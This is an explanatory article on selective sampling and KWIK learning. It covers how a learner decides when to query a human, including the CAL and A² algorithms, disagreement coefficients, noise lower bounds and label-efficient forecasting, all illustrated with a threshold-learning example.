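# Selective sampling and KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning: how a learner can limit its queries to a human

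## The problem: a stream of questions and a human whose time is limited

Selective sampling and KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning are two machine learning approaches to the same problem. A program has to answer a long series of questions, and a human could give the right answer to any of them, but each answer takes some of the human's time. Both approaches give the program a rule for deciding whether to ask the human about each question. A selective sampling algorithm answers every question itself, requests the correct answer to some of them, and makes a limited number of errors. A KWIK algorithm answers only when it is sure to be accurate. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and the human answers, which can happen only a limited number of times.

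Human answers are often the most expensive part of a machine learning project. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories, which took 48,940 people in 167 countries more than two years to label. In medicine the person answering may have to be a specialist, and in robotics an answer may require a physical experiment. Unlabelled data is usually easy to collect. Recorded speech, for instance, is plentiful, but transcribing it is slow.

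### The protocol

The program that sees the questions is the learner, and each question is an input. The learner and the human go through a series of rounds:

1. An input arrives.
2. The learner predicts the correct answer or makes a query, which is a request to the human for the correct answer to that input.
3. If the learner made a query, it sees the correct answer. If it only predicted, it sees nothing, and does not find out whether it was right.

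In the second step of selective sampling, the learner always makes a prediction and then decides whether to ask the human for the answer. The query count, which many papers call label complexity, is the total number of queries over a run.

The third step separates this problem from ordinary online prediction. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) uses the example of forecasting whether it will rain tomorrow. The forecaster sees the answer the next day, so it learns from every round. A learner that sorts requests on someone's behalf gets feedback only when it asks, so if it approves a request that the person would have declined, it may go on approving similar ones indefinitely.

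### A running example with 1,024 hypotheses

Suppose a person receives requests, each with a score x between 1 and 1,023, and approves a request when its score is higher than some cut c. The learner has to predict the person's decisions without knowing c. The cut can be any whole number from 0 (approve everything) to 1,023 (approve nothing), so the learner starts with 1,024 possible rules.

A learner free to choose its own questions can find c by binary search. Suppose the true cut is 700. The learner first asks about a request with score 512. The person declines it, so c is at least 512. The learner next asks about 768, and the person approves, so c lies between 512 and 767. The remaining questions are 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 702 and 701. Each answer halves the number of possible cuts, which starts at 1,024, so only 700 is left after ten queries. No strategy can guarantee finding c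 in nine queries, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 cuts.

Learning theory has long allowed for questions of this kind. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave his learner a routine called ORACLE, to which it could submit any input it considered critical, and noted that in a real system the oracle "may be a human expert". Later authors call such questions membership queries.

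In a stream, the learner can no longer choose which score to ask about. If the current request has score 903, the learner must deal with it, even if a request with score 512 would be far more informative. It could invent a request with score 512 and ask about that, but this would take up the person's time and leave the real request unanswered. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) also raises a statistical objection. A learner that makes up its own inputs without knowing which ones are common risks studying inputs quite unlike those it will face. The paper instead proposes getting each example in two steps. The learner first draws an input without its answer, which takes little effort, and then decides whether the answer is worth asking for. For the query rules that follow, the question is how many queries the learner needs for the same 1,024 cuts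 when it can ask only about inputs that arrive.

### Hypotheses, streams and ways of counting errors

The hypothesis class, written H, is the set of candidate rules in which the learner looks for the right one. In the example, H contains the 1,024 cuts, so |H| = 1,024. The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every answer so far. After the first three answers in the search for 700, the version space was the 128 cuts from 640 to 767.

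A setting is realizable if one hypothesis in the class is exactly right. The running example is realizable by construction. If the person looked at more than the score, or approved a request with score 650 on Monday and declined an identical one on Friday, no cut would fit all the decisions, and the setting would be agnostic.

The other assumption is about how the inputs are generated. In an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") stream, every input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so past inputs are representative of future ones. In an adversarial stream, the inputs may come in any order, even in response to the learner's behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz mentions email filtering, where spammers adapt to the filter. The adversarial assumption can be the right one even without an actual adversary, because a guarantee for adversarial streams covers every stream, including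 one that drifts with the seasons.

A mistake is a wrong prediction. In a realizable setting, a perfect rule exists, so it makes sense to count mistakes directly. In an agnostic setting, even the best hypothesis makes some mistakes, so the usual measure is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a reference, here the best hypothesis in the class. If each mistake has a loss of 1, a learner that makes 130 mistakes while the best hypothesis makes 100 has a regret of 30.

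Low regret is impossible without some restriction on the adversary. Shalev-Shwartz credits the argument to Thomas Cover, and it needs only two hypotheses, "always approve" and "always decline". The adversary waits for each prediction and then declares the opposite correct, so the learner makes T mistakes over T rounds. One of the two hypotheses matches at least half of the declared answers and so makes at most T/2 mistakes, which means the learner's regret is at least T/2. The adversary can't do this in a realizable setting, because its answers must all fit a single hypothesis. The learner can also prevent it by randomizing its predictions, provided that the adversary must fix each answer before the learner makes its random choice for that round. A randomizing learner that sees every answer can keep its expected regret below √(0.5 · ln|H| · T). For 1,024 cuts and 10,000 requests, that bound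 is about 186 more mistakes than the best cut makes, or fewer than two per hundred requests.

### Two older guarantees

Selective sampling and KWIK learning both build on guarantees from the 1980s. The older is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced. The learner receives a batch of inputs with their answers, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. It must then produce a rule that is approximately right (error rate at most ε) with high probability (at least 1 − δ). Valiant's own version was narrower. His learner drew only positive examples, had to run in feasible time, and produced a rule that never accepted a negative case but might reject a small fraction of positive ones. The modern definition, as Zhu gives it, allows errors in both directions and also covers the agnostic case, where the learner's error rate may exceed that of the best hypothesis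 by at most ε.

To find the batch size for the running example, take ε = 1% and δ = 5%. A cut with an error rate above 1% agrees with n independent answers with probability below 0.99ⁿ. At most 1,023 cuts can be that bad, so the chance that any of them agrees with all n answers is below 1,023 × 0.99ⁿ, which drops under 5% at n = 988. Fewer answers are enough, because the cuts lie in order along a line. If the nearest bad cut on each side of c is ruled out, so are all those further out, and only two cuts need checking. The condition becomes 2 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 5%, which holds at n = 368. Binary search needs only ten answers to find c exactly. In general, as Zhu notes, a learner of cuts that takes random examples needs a number of answers that grows like 1/ε, while binary search needs a number that grows like log(1/ε).

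A PAC guarantee depends on the assumption that future requests will resemble the batch. Suppose the true cut is 700 and the learner settles on 690. It is wrong only for scores from 691 to 700. If all 1,023 scores are equally common, its error rate is just under 1%, which meets the target. But if next month's requests all have scores from 691 to 700, the learner will get every one wrong.

The second guarantee, the mistake bound, requires no assumption about the inputs. It is the largest number of wrong predictions that a learner can make on any stream in the realizable setting. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that predicts from the very first input and is told after each prediction whether it was correct. His simplest method, the halving algorithm, keeps the version space, predicts whatever the majority of the remaining hypotheses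 predict, and after each round discards those that were wrong. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the version space, while the correct hypothesis always stays. A set of |H| hypotheses can be halved at most log₂|H| times before only one is left, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is ten for 1,024 cuts.

Majority voting matters because a learner that simply picks some hypothesis consistent with the past has a much weaker mistake bound, |H| − 1. In the running example, suppose the true cut is 1,023, so that the person declines everything, and the scores arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner that always uses the lowest cut still possible starts with c = 0 and wrongly approves the request with score 1, which eliminates only that cut. It then moves to c = 1, wrongly approves the request with score 2, and continues in this way, making 1,023 mistakes in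 a row. On the same stream, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, at the last score, where the two remaining cuts are tied.

A mistake bound gives no information about when the mistakes will occur. Littlestone points out that a stream might repeat one input any number of times before it moves on to inputs that the learner cannot yet handle. A long run of correct predictions is therefore no evidence that the learner has already made its ten mistakes. The halving algorithm also has to consult every remaining hypothesis on every round, which is feasible with 1,024 hypotheses but infeasible with the extremely large classes common in practice.

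Neither guarantee accounts for the human time spent giving feedback, which is what we most want to save. The PAC learner needs answers for its whole batch, including the many inputs it could already have answered. The mistake-bound learner needs feedback on every round. Littlestone shows that the halving algorithm keeps its bound if it updates only after mistakes, but a person still has to find the mistakes. Over 10,000 requests, that person would check every prediction to catch ten errors.

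### Two contracts for a learner that must ask

Selective sampling and KWIK learning both count the answers a learner requests from the human, but they offer different guarantees. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, define a selective sampling algorithm as one that decides, from the data observed so far, whether to ask for the answer to each new input. The algorithm predicts on every round and may be wrong on some. Its guarantee covers both mistakes (or regret) and queries, and a designer can usually reduce one by allowing more of the other.

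*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK contract, which does not allow that trade. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must be accurate. When the learner cannot guarantee this, it must say "I don't know", and only the number of these refusals is bounded. The ban on errors comes from PAC learning, and the adversarial inputs come from the mistake-bound model.

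| | When the learner gets the correct answer | What the guarantee limits | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | For an initial batch of inputs | Error rate on later inputs | i.i.d. |
| Mistake bound | After every prediction, or at least every wrong one | Number of mistakes | Adversarial |
| Selective sampling | When it makes a query | Mistakes or regret, and queries | Either, depending on the algorithm |
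| KWIK | When it says "I don't know" | Number of "I don't know"s, with no wrong predictions allowed | Adversarial |

Suppose the version space in the running example has shrunk to the 200 cuts from 600 to 799. A request with score 850 arrives. It would be approved under all 200 cuts, so a learner under either contract can predict "approve" without querying the human. The next request, with score 790, would be approved under 190 cuts and declined under ten. A selective sampling algorithm may go with the large majority and skip the query, but it will then make an occasional error without finding out. A KWIK learner has to query the human, because one of the ten might be the true cut.

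Which contract is better depends on how much harm an error does. A few mistakes in sorting newsletters are acceptable in exchange for fewer interruptions, but a few mistakes in releasing large payments would be hard to justify. A learner that meets the stricter contract can easily be converted to the looser one. Li and colleagues observe that a KWIK learner that guesses wherever it would have said "I don't know" makes no more mistakes than its bound on refusals. This conversion assumes the feedback of the mistake-bound model, so it does not save the human any answers. Li and colleagues left open whether selective sampling algorithms could be modified to satisfy the KWIK conditions.

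### Origins

Atlas, Cohn and Ladner (1989), in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, used the term "selective sampling" for training neural networks on examples from regions that the network had not yet learned. Their 1994 article formalized the idea for noise-free answers and inputs from a fixed distribution. About a decade later, researchers in online learning dropped the assumption of a fixed distribution. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, analysed a forecaster who sees the true outcome only on request and can make a limited number of requests. The 2006 work on linear classification gave worst-case guarantees for learners that decide at random whether to query.

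KWIK learning came out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Several algorithms there already tracked which parts of their environment they had estimated accurately, and Li and colleagues based a general definition on this practice. Adversarial inputs were a natural choice because such a program's next input depends on the action it has just taken. From 2016, the idea also interested researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, who wanted systems that could recognise when to defer to a human.

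## Querying when the remaining hypotheses disagree

A learner can save the human's time by asking only when the earlier answers leave the new answer open. Cohn and colleagues built their 1994 algorithm on this idea, and later authors call it CAL, after the initials of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The learner keeps the version space and handles each input as follows:

1. An input x arrives.
2. The learner checks whether any two hypotheses in the version space give different answers on x.
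3. If two of them differ, the learner queries the human and removes every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer.
4. If they all agree, the learner gives the answer they share and does not query.

In the realizable case, the answer inferred in step 4 is always right. The true hypothesis is in the version space at the start, and correct answers from the human never remove it, so when all the remaining hypotheses agree, they agree with the true one. This holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. Only the number of queries depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

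Cohn and colleagues call the set of inputs on which surviving hypotheses disagree the region of uncertainty. Most later papers call it the disagreement region. Its probability is the chance that the next input will require a query, and also an upper bound on the error rate of every surviving hypothesis. If the person in the running example has declined a score of 640 and approved one of 768, the 127 scores from 641 to 767 are still uncertain, which is 12.4% of the 1,023 scores. A learner that stopped asking then and picked any surviving cut would be wrong on at most 12.4% of requests.

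For cuts, the learner only has to remember the highest score declined and the lowest score approved. Other classes are too large to list, but the learner may still be able to test whether the remaining hypotheses disagree. In the lecture slides *Active learning*, Tosh reduces this test to two fitting problems. The learner looks for a hypothesis that fits all past answers and predicts "yes" on x, and for another that fits them and predicts "no". It queries if both exist.

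### The expected number of queries for 1,024 cuts

Suppose that all 1,023 scores are equally likely on every round and that the true cut is c, so the person declines scores 1 to c. Once the learner sees the person decline one of these scores, it can infer the answer for every lower score. It therefore queries c − 1 only if that score arrives before c, and c − 2 only if that score arrives before both c − 1 and c.

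In general, the learner queries the i-th closest declined score to the cut only if that score arrives before the i − 1 closer ones. Each of these i scores is equally likely to arrive first, so the probability is 1/i. The learner never queries the same score twice. The expected number of queries about declined scores is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/c,

which is the harmonic number H_c. The same argument works for the approved scores. With a scores on the declined side of the cut and b on the approved side, the expected total is **H_a + H_b**.

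The harmonic number H_n is close to ln n + 0.577, so it grows slowly. A cut of 512 gives H_512 + H_511 = 6.82 + 6.81, or about 14 queries. The cut of 700 gives 13.5. If the person approves everything, one side is empty and the total is 7.5. The standard deviation across runs is about 3, so a run with more than 20 queries is uncommon.

These totals cover a stream of any length and are far below the PAC learner's 368 answers. They are three or four queries more than binary search needs, because the learner has to wait for inputs. Most of the queries come early. With a cut of 700, the chance that the next request needs a query is about 18% after ten requests, 2% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The learner knows the exact cut when scores 700 and 701 have both arrived, which takes about 1,535 requests on average.

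### The disagreement coefficient

The result for cuts depends on the disagreement region shrinking quickly. *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) introduced the disagreement coefficient θ, which measures how quickly the region shrinks for any hypothesis class.

The definition starts with the distance between two hypotheses, which is the probability that they give different answers on a random input. For a radius r, take all hypotheses within distance r of the true hypothesis h*. Let DIS(h*, r) be the set of inputs on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree. Then

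θ = the largest value, over all r, of Pr(x is in DIS(h*, r)) / r.

*Activized Learning* (2011) describes θ informally as the rate at which the region of disagreement collapses, relative to the distance from the target. If θ is small, hypotheses that are each nearly right can disagree on only a few inputs. If θ is large, such hypotheses may each err on a few different inputs, so that together they leave most inputs uncertain.

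For cuts, θ is 2. If h* = 700 and the radius is 10/1,023, or about 1%, the cuts within that distance run from 690 to 710, and they disagree on the 20 scores from 691 to 710. The disagreement region's probability is therefore twice the radius. The same holds for any other small radius, because the nearby cuts lie on both sides of h*. For linear separators, which split inputs with a straight boundary, θ can grow with the number of features. When the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ is of order √d.

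The query bound also depends on the VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexible a hypothesis class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Cuts have d = 1 because no cut can approve a lower score and decline a higher one. Linear separators through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d.

To reach an error rate of ε, CAL needs on the order of **θ · d · log(1/ε)** queries, apart from further logarithmic factors. A passive learner, which gets answers to random inputs, needs at least on the order of **d/ε**. Tosh proves the CAL bound in a few steps:

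1. After t rounds, the learner has a correct answer for all t inputs, because its inferred answers are as good as the human's. It can use them like a fully answered random batch.
2. By the PAC argument, every surviving hypothesis then has an error rate of at most about d · log(t)/t, with high probability.
3. All survivors therefore lie within that distance of h*, and the next input needs a query only if it falls in the disagreement region for that radius. The probability is at most θ · d · log(t)/t.
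4. Adding these probabilities over the rounds gives a total that grows only logarithmically, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is close to ln n.

Suppose the target error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. The passive requirement becomes 100 times larger, while log(1/ε) only doubles.

### Where the saving disappears

CAL can improve on passive learning only if θ, measured down to radius ε, grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε shrinks. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) restates this condition from Hanneke's work.

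Narrow intervals violate this condition. Suppose the person approves requests only in some band of ten consecutive scores, and the learner has to find the band among all possible intervals. A declined score rules out only the intervals that contain it, so until the first approval, any new score could be inside or outside the band, and the learner has to query it. Each of the 1,013 declined scores has a 1 in 11 chance of arriving before all ten approved ones, so the learner makes about 92 queries on average before its first approval. It then has to find the band's two edges, and each search is similar to the search for a cut.

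No other query rule would help much. If the scores are divided into 102 separate bands of ten, even a learner that could choose its questions freely would rule out only one band with each declined score, and would need about 50 queries on average to find the right one. A learner that declined everything would be wrong on 0.98% of requests, so it can skip the search only if that error rate is acceptable. In Tosh's slides, an interval that covers a fraction w of evenly distributed inputs has θ = max(1/w, 4). When w is about ε, the query count is of order 1/ε, as in passive learning.

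Hanneke and Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses a measure called the star number, which does not depend on how common each input is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs where, starting from some hypothesis, any one answer can be changed alone without leaving the class. From a cut of 700, only the answers for 700 and 701 can change alone, so the star number of cuts is 2. From an empty interval, any one of the 1,023 answers can change alone, so the star number of intervals is 1,023. In the realizable case, active learning needs clearly fewer labels than passive learning when the star number is far below d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. With ε = 1%, d/ε is 100 for cuts, far above their star number, but only 200 for intervals, which is below theirs.

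Cohn and colleagues had already noticed the difficulty with flexible models such as large neural networks. A network may be wrong on few inputs, but it could be wrong in so many places that the disagreement region covers almost every input. They warned that selective sampling might not take effect until it is no longer needed.

They also could not compute the disagreement region of a neural network exactly, so they approximated it with two networks. Both fit all the answers so far, but one classifies as few other inputs as possible as "yes" and the other as many as possible. The learner queries where the two differ. They tested this method on predicting whether an electrical power system was operating safely. All networks began with 500 random examples. With 300 additional examples, the error rate was 5.17% when the learner selected them and 5.47% when they were random. With 2,000 additional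 examples, the rates were 4.21% and 4.82%. These gains are far from exponential, although the learner chose all its additional examples in a single batch, so it could not adjust its choices as the answers came in.

### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) independently developed a similar method, query by committee. The learner draws two hypotheses at random from the version space and queries if they disagree, rather than checking whether any two hypotheses in the space disagree. Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby (1997) analysed the method in a Bayesian setting, where the learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and draws the committee according to the updated probabilities.

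In the earlier example, the version space holds 200 equally likely cuts, from 600 to 799. A request with score 700 splits the cuts in half, so two random cuts disagree with probability 50%. A score of 790 splits them 190 to 10, so two random cuts disagree with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. CAL would query both requests. The committee usually skips the request at 790, where the likely answer would remove only 10 cuts.

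The committee therefore gets more information from each query. If all 1,024 cuts are equally likely at the start, it needs about 11.6 queries on average to find the true one, while CAL needs 13.0. But it queries the human on only about a third of the requests where surviving cuts disagree. The learner has to answer the rest without a guarantee of being right, and it may have to wait longer for the requests that would identify the true cut.

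The committee method is also only practical if the learner can draw random hypotheses from the version space. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, note that this is possible in some cases, including linear separators with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. For that case, Freund and colleagues showed that the number of queries grows like d · log(1/ε), an exponential improvement over d/ε. Cohn and colleagues credit Freund's group with showing that a larger committee gives a more accurate estimate of a query's usefulness.

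### When the human's answers contain errors

CAL relies on every answer being right, so one wrong answer can cause lasting errors. Suppose the true cut is 700, but the person accidentally approves the first request, which has a score of 400. The learner removes all cuts from 400 upwards, including the right one. Every remaining cut approves all scores of 400 or more, so the learner never asks about them. It will wrongly approve every request with a score from 400 to 700, which is 29% of all requests.

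The learner also cannot detect the problem. It queries only when both answers are still possible, so no answer can contradict the version space. If the person answers 2% of queries wrongly and a run takes 13 or 14 queries, roughly one run in four will contain at least one wrong answer.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) repaired this with A², short for "agnostic active". *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) calls it the first general-purpose agnostic algorithm with a proven improvement over passive learning. A² no longer removes a hypothesis for one wrong answer. It works in phases:

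1. The learner collects a sample of answers, querying only inputs on which surviving hypotheses disagree.
2. It calculates the error rate of each surviving hypothesis on this sample.
3. It removes a hypothesis only if its error rate is so much higher than the lowest one that chance is an implausible explanation.
4. It begins a new phase with the smaller set of hypotheses and the smaller disagreement region.

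This takes many more answers than a noise-free search. For 1,024 hypotheses and 1,000 answers, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every measured error rate is within 7.3 percentage points of the true one. The learner can discard a hypothesis only if its measured error rate exceeds the lowest one by more than twice that, or 14.6 points. Later phases can detect smaller differences in overall error because they concentrate on fewer inputs. If the remaining hypotheses disagree on 30% of requests, a 14.6-point difference on those requests is a 4.4-point difference over the whole stream.

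Hanneke's 2007 analysis showed that the number of queries A² needs grows as θ² · (1 + ν²/ε²) · d, apart from logarithmic factors. Here ν is the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class, and the learner aims for an error rate of at most ν + ε.

Dasgupta and colleagues found a simpler method whose query count grows with θ instead of θ², and which does not need to store the version space. The learner keeps two lists. S contains inputs for which it inferred the answer, and T contains inputs for which it asked. When a new input x arrives, the learner does the following:

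1. It looks for the hypothesis that answers "yes" on x, agrees with everything in S and makes the fewest errors on T.
2. It does the same for "no".
3. It compares the two hypotheses' error rates on S and T together. If one is worse by more than a threshold Δ, the learner infers the other's answer and adds x to S.
4. Otherwise, it queries the human and adds x to T.

Suppose the best cut is 700 and the person answers 10% of requests wrongly, whatever their score. A request with score 900 arrives. The best cut that approves it is 700, with an error rate of about 10%. A cut that declines it must be at least 900, which raises the error rate to about 26%. Once the learner has seen enough requests for a gap of 16 percentage points to exceed Δ, it can infer "approve" without asking. For a score of 710, the gap is less than one percentage point, so the learner keeps asking for much longer.

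The inferred answers in S are a more reliable guide to the best hypothesis than the human's answers in T. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best hypothesis agrees with every answer in S, but it may disagree with some of the human's answers. The learner can also safely use S when comparing the error rates of two candidate hypotheses. Both candidates agree with all of S, so any errors in S count equally against both and cancel out. The method is also guaranteed never to need many more answers than ordinary passive learning would.

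The experiments used streams of 10,000 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For cuts with random slips, the number of queries was exponentially smaller than the number of inputs. When the noise was concentrated near the cut, it was only polynomially smaller, because the answers there were close to coin flips. For intervals, the learner started slowly, as expected, querying every input for a time roughly proportional to 1/w. In one run with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and 10% slips, the learner made 2,141 queries. The early queries were spread over the whole range, and the later ones clustered around the interval's two edges.

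Another repair, proposed in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), is to query each input with a probability that depends on how much the surviving hypotheses disagree about it. Each answer is then weighted by the inverse of that probability, so an answer to an input that had a 10% chance of a query counts ten times. On average, the weighted answers give the same error rates as a full set of answers would, so selective querying does not bias the comparison between hypotheses. Very small query probabilities are risky, however, because a single answer can then carry an enormous weight.

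Later versions made the approach more practical. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) removed the need for a version space. Hsu and Langford, in *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, describe the resulting method as combining disagreement-based sampling with importance weighting, and as working with any loss function and any optimization-based learning algorithm. In experiments in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015), methods of this kind typically beat passive learning, but the gain depended on how well they were tuned.

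### How many queries noise makes unavoidable

None of these methods can restore the exponential saving in every noisy setting. Kääriäinen (2006) proved that, for any ν between 0 and 1/2, every active learner needs on the order of (ν/ε)² queries on some distributions. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford raised this lower bound to the order of d · ν²/ε². Tosh states their theorem for ν between 2ε and 1/4 and for learners that succeed with probability at least 1/2.

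A simple case shows where the squared term comes from. Suppose ν is about 10%, the learner wants to be within ε = 1% of the best hypothesis, and all the noise falls on one type of request. This type makes up 20% of the stream, and the person approves it either 52.5% or 47.5% of the time. The better fixed answer is then wrong on 9.5% of all requests, and the worse one on 10.5%. To choose between them, the learner has to detect a five-point difference between approvals and declines. That takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 answers about this type of request, and the learner can't make each answer more informative by choosing different questions.

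An active learner can still make fewer queries here by asking only about the noisy type. A passive learner meets that type only once in five requests, so it needs five times as many answers. More generally, passive learning needs on the order of d · ν/ε² answers when noise dominates. In the worst case, an active learner can reduce this by at most a factor of about 1/ν, or roughly ten with 10% noise. At that noise level, with a VC dimension of 1 and constants ignored, the lower bound for active learning is 100 queries for ε = 1% and 10,000 for ε = 0.1%.

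This is a worst-case result, and Tosh remarks that the distribution behind it is "not very 'natural'". The experiments with random slips show that milder noise can leave most of the saving intact. Zhu observes that most theoretical guarantees of large savings rely on such low-noise assumptions and on simple hypothesis classes. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) shows that a learner allowed to abstain on the hardest inputs can sometimes avoid the noise bound.

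The older upper bounds also leave a gap, because they contain θ and the lower bound doesn't. For a class with a large θ, the upper bounds cannot show that active learning helps. Research on this question continues, and *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Hanneke titled "Agnostic active learning is always better than passive learning". The title's claim concerns the agnostic setting, so it would not imply that active learning helps find a narrow interval when answers are error-free.

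The i.i.d. assumption matters more when the human's answers are noisy. If the stream changes, CAL may need many more queries, but its inferred answers stay correct as long as the human's answers are correct. A² and the method of Dasgupta and colleagues infer answers from error rates on past inputs, so a change in the stream can also make their inferred answers wrong.

In the 2016 research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered active learning as a way for AI systems to recognise ambiguous cases and ask a person about them. They retold the story of a classifier meant to distinguish Soviet from American tanks that instead learned to distinguish sunny from cloudy photographs. A learner that kept both hypotheses in its version space would ask about an American tank photographed in sunshine. But they thought the usual assumptions,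 that the hypothesis class is very simple or that the inputs are i.i.d., were far too strong for general use. For example, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks as American ones after learning that the classifier was in use.

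## Querying at random, with a probability the learner sets

CAL and its successors depend on an i.i.d. stream to save queries. A learner that decides at random when to ask can still limit its queries on an adversarial stream, even if no hypothesis fits the human's decisions.

### Why the adversary must not foresee the queries

Suppose a learner is allowed to query a person on 10,000 of 100,000 identical requests, and it queries every tenth one. An adversary who knows this can prepare two versions of the stream that have the same answers in the queried rounds. In the other 90,000 rounds, the person approves every request in one version and declines every request in the other.

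The learner sees the same answers in both versions, so it cannot tell them apart. Each prediction it makes in an unqueried round is wrong in one of the two, so in at least one version it makes 45,000 mistakes or more. In that version, one of the fixed rules "always approve" and "always decline" is right in all 90,000 unqueried rounds and makes at most 10,000 mistakes in total. The learner's regret is therefore at least 35,000. A more complicated deterministic schedule has the same weakness, because the adversary can work it out in advance.

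Now suppose the learner tosses a biased coin in each round and asks with probability 10%. The adversary may know this probability and the results of all earlier tosses, but it has to fix each answer before the toss for that round, so it can no longer put misleading answers only in the rounds the learner will query. If "always decline" is right in 90% of all rounds, it will be right in about 90% of the queried rounds too. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) notes that a forecaster must randomize its queries to achieve a non-trivial result here, and that a biased coin is enough.

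### The label-efficient forecaster

Helmbold and Panizza proposed this problem under the name label-efficient prediction, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues determined in 2005 how low the regret can be for a given number of queries. The learner has N experts, which can be any sources of predictions, such as the 1,024 cuts of the running example or 100 existing classifiers. It wants to do almost as well as the best expert over n rounds with about m queries. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the algorithm as follows:

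1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the learner picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and makes that expert's prediction.
3. The learner tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability ε = m/n.
4. On heads, it queries the human and multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η · loss/ε), where the loss is 1 if the expert was wrong and 0 if it was right. The number η sets how fast the weights change.
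5. On tails, it leaves the weights alone.

Step 4 divides each loss by the query probability, as importance-weighted active learning does. The estimated total is therefore unbiased (right on average), though it can be off in a single run. If ε = 1% and an expert makes 30,000 mistakes in 100,000 rounds, the learner sees about 300 of them, and its estimate averages 30,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,700.

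The expected regret is at most

n · η/(2ε) + (ln N)/η.

The first term grows when the weights change faster, because the learner then reacts too strongly to noisy estimates. The second term is the regret from starting without knowing which expert is best, and it shrinks when the weights change faster. Their sum is smallest when η = √(2m · ln N)/n, which gives an expected regret of at most **n · √(2 ln N / m)**.

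For 100,000 rounds and 100 experts, the bound works out as follows:

| Expected queries | Bound on expected regret | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,597 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 3,035 | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 960 | 1.0% |

With 1,000 queries, the recommended η reduces an expert's weight by about 9% for each mistake the learner sees. Halving the regret takes four times as many queries. The share of rounds in the last column depends on m but not on n, so with 1,000 queries it is 9.6% for both 100,000 and a million requests. Increasing the number of experts from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%.

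These figures are averages over the learner's coin tosses. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi slightly lower the coin's probability of heads, so that the number of queries stays below m, and prove that the regret is at most 2n · √(ln N / m) + 6n · √(ln(4N/δ) / m). With m = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this bound is about 22,300, seven times the bound on the average regret.

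### How good the bound is

No other query rule can do much better in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this for two experts, "always approve" and "always decline", by having the person decide at random with a slight bias. The probability of approval is either 1/2 + 1/(4√m) or 1/2 − 1/(4√m), where m is the number of answers the learner gets, and the learner doesn't know which. For m = 1,000, these are 50.8% and 49.2%. After those 1,000 answers, any learner still has at least a 28% chance of favouring the wrong side, which lowers its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Its regret over 100,000 rounds is therefore at least about 443. In general, the regret over n rounds is at least 0.14 · n/√m, whichever rounds the learner asks about, because all rounds are equally informative.

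For a number of experts N that is a power of two, the lower bound is about 0.038 · n · √(log₂N / m). It depends on n, N and m in the same way as the upper bound, but its constant is much smaller. With two experts and 1,000 queries, the best achievable regret is between 443 and 3,723.

Easier streams allow much lower regret. If the best expert makes no mistakes, the bound falls to the order of n · ln(Nn)/m. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,600 for 1,000 queries and 160 for 10,000. The forecaster can also handle a stream with no fixed end by restarting in periods that double in length. Its average regret per round then goes to zero as long as the number of queries grows faster than log n · log log n. This result describes the very long run. For a million rounds, the product is only 86 (using base-2 logarithms), and with that many queries and 100 experts, the basic bound would still allow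 extra mistakes in a third of all rounds.

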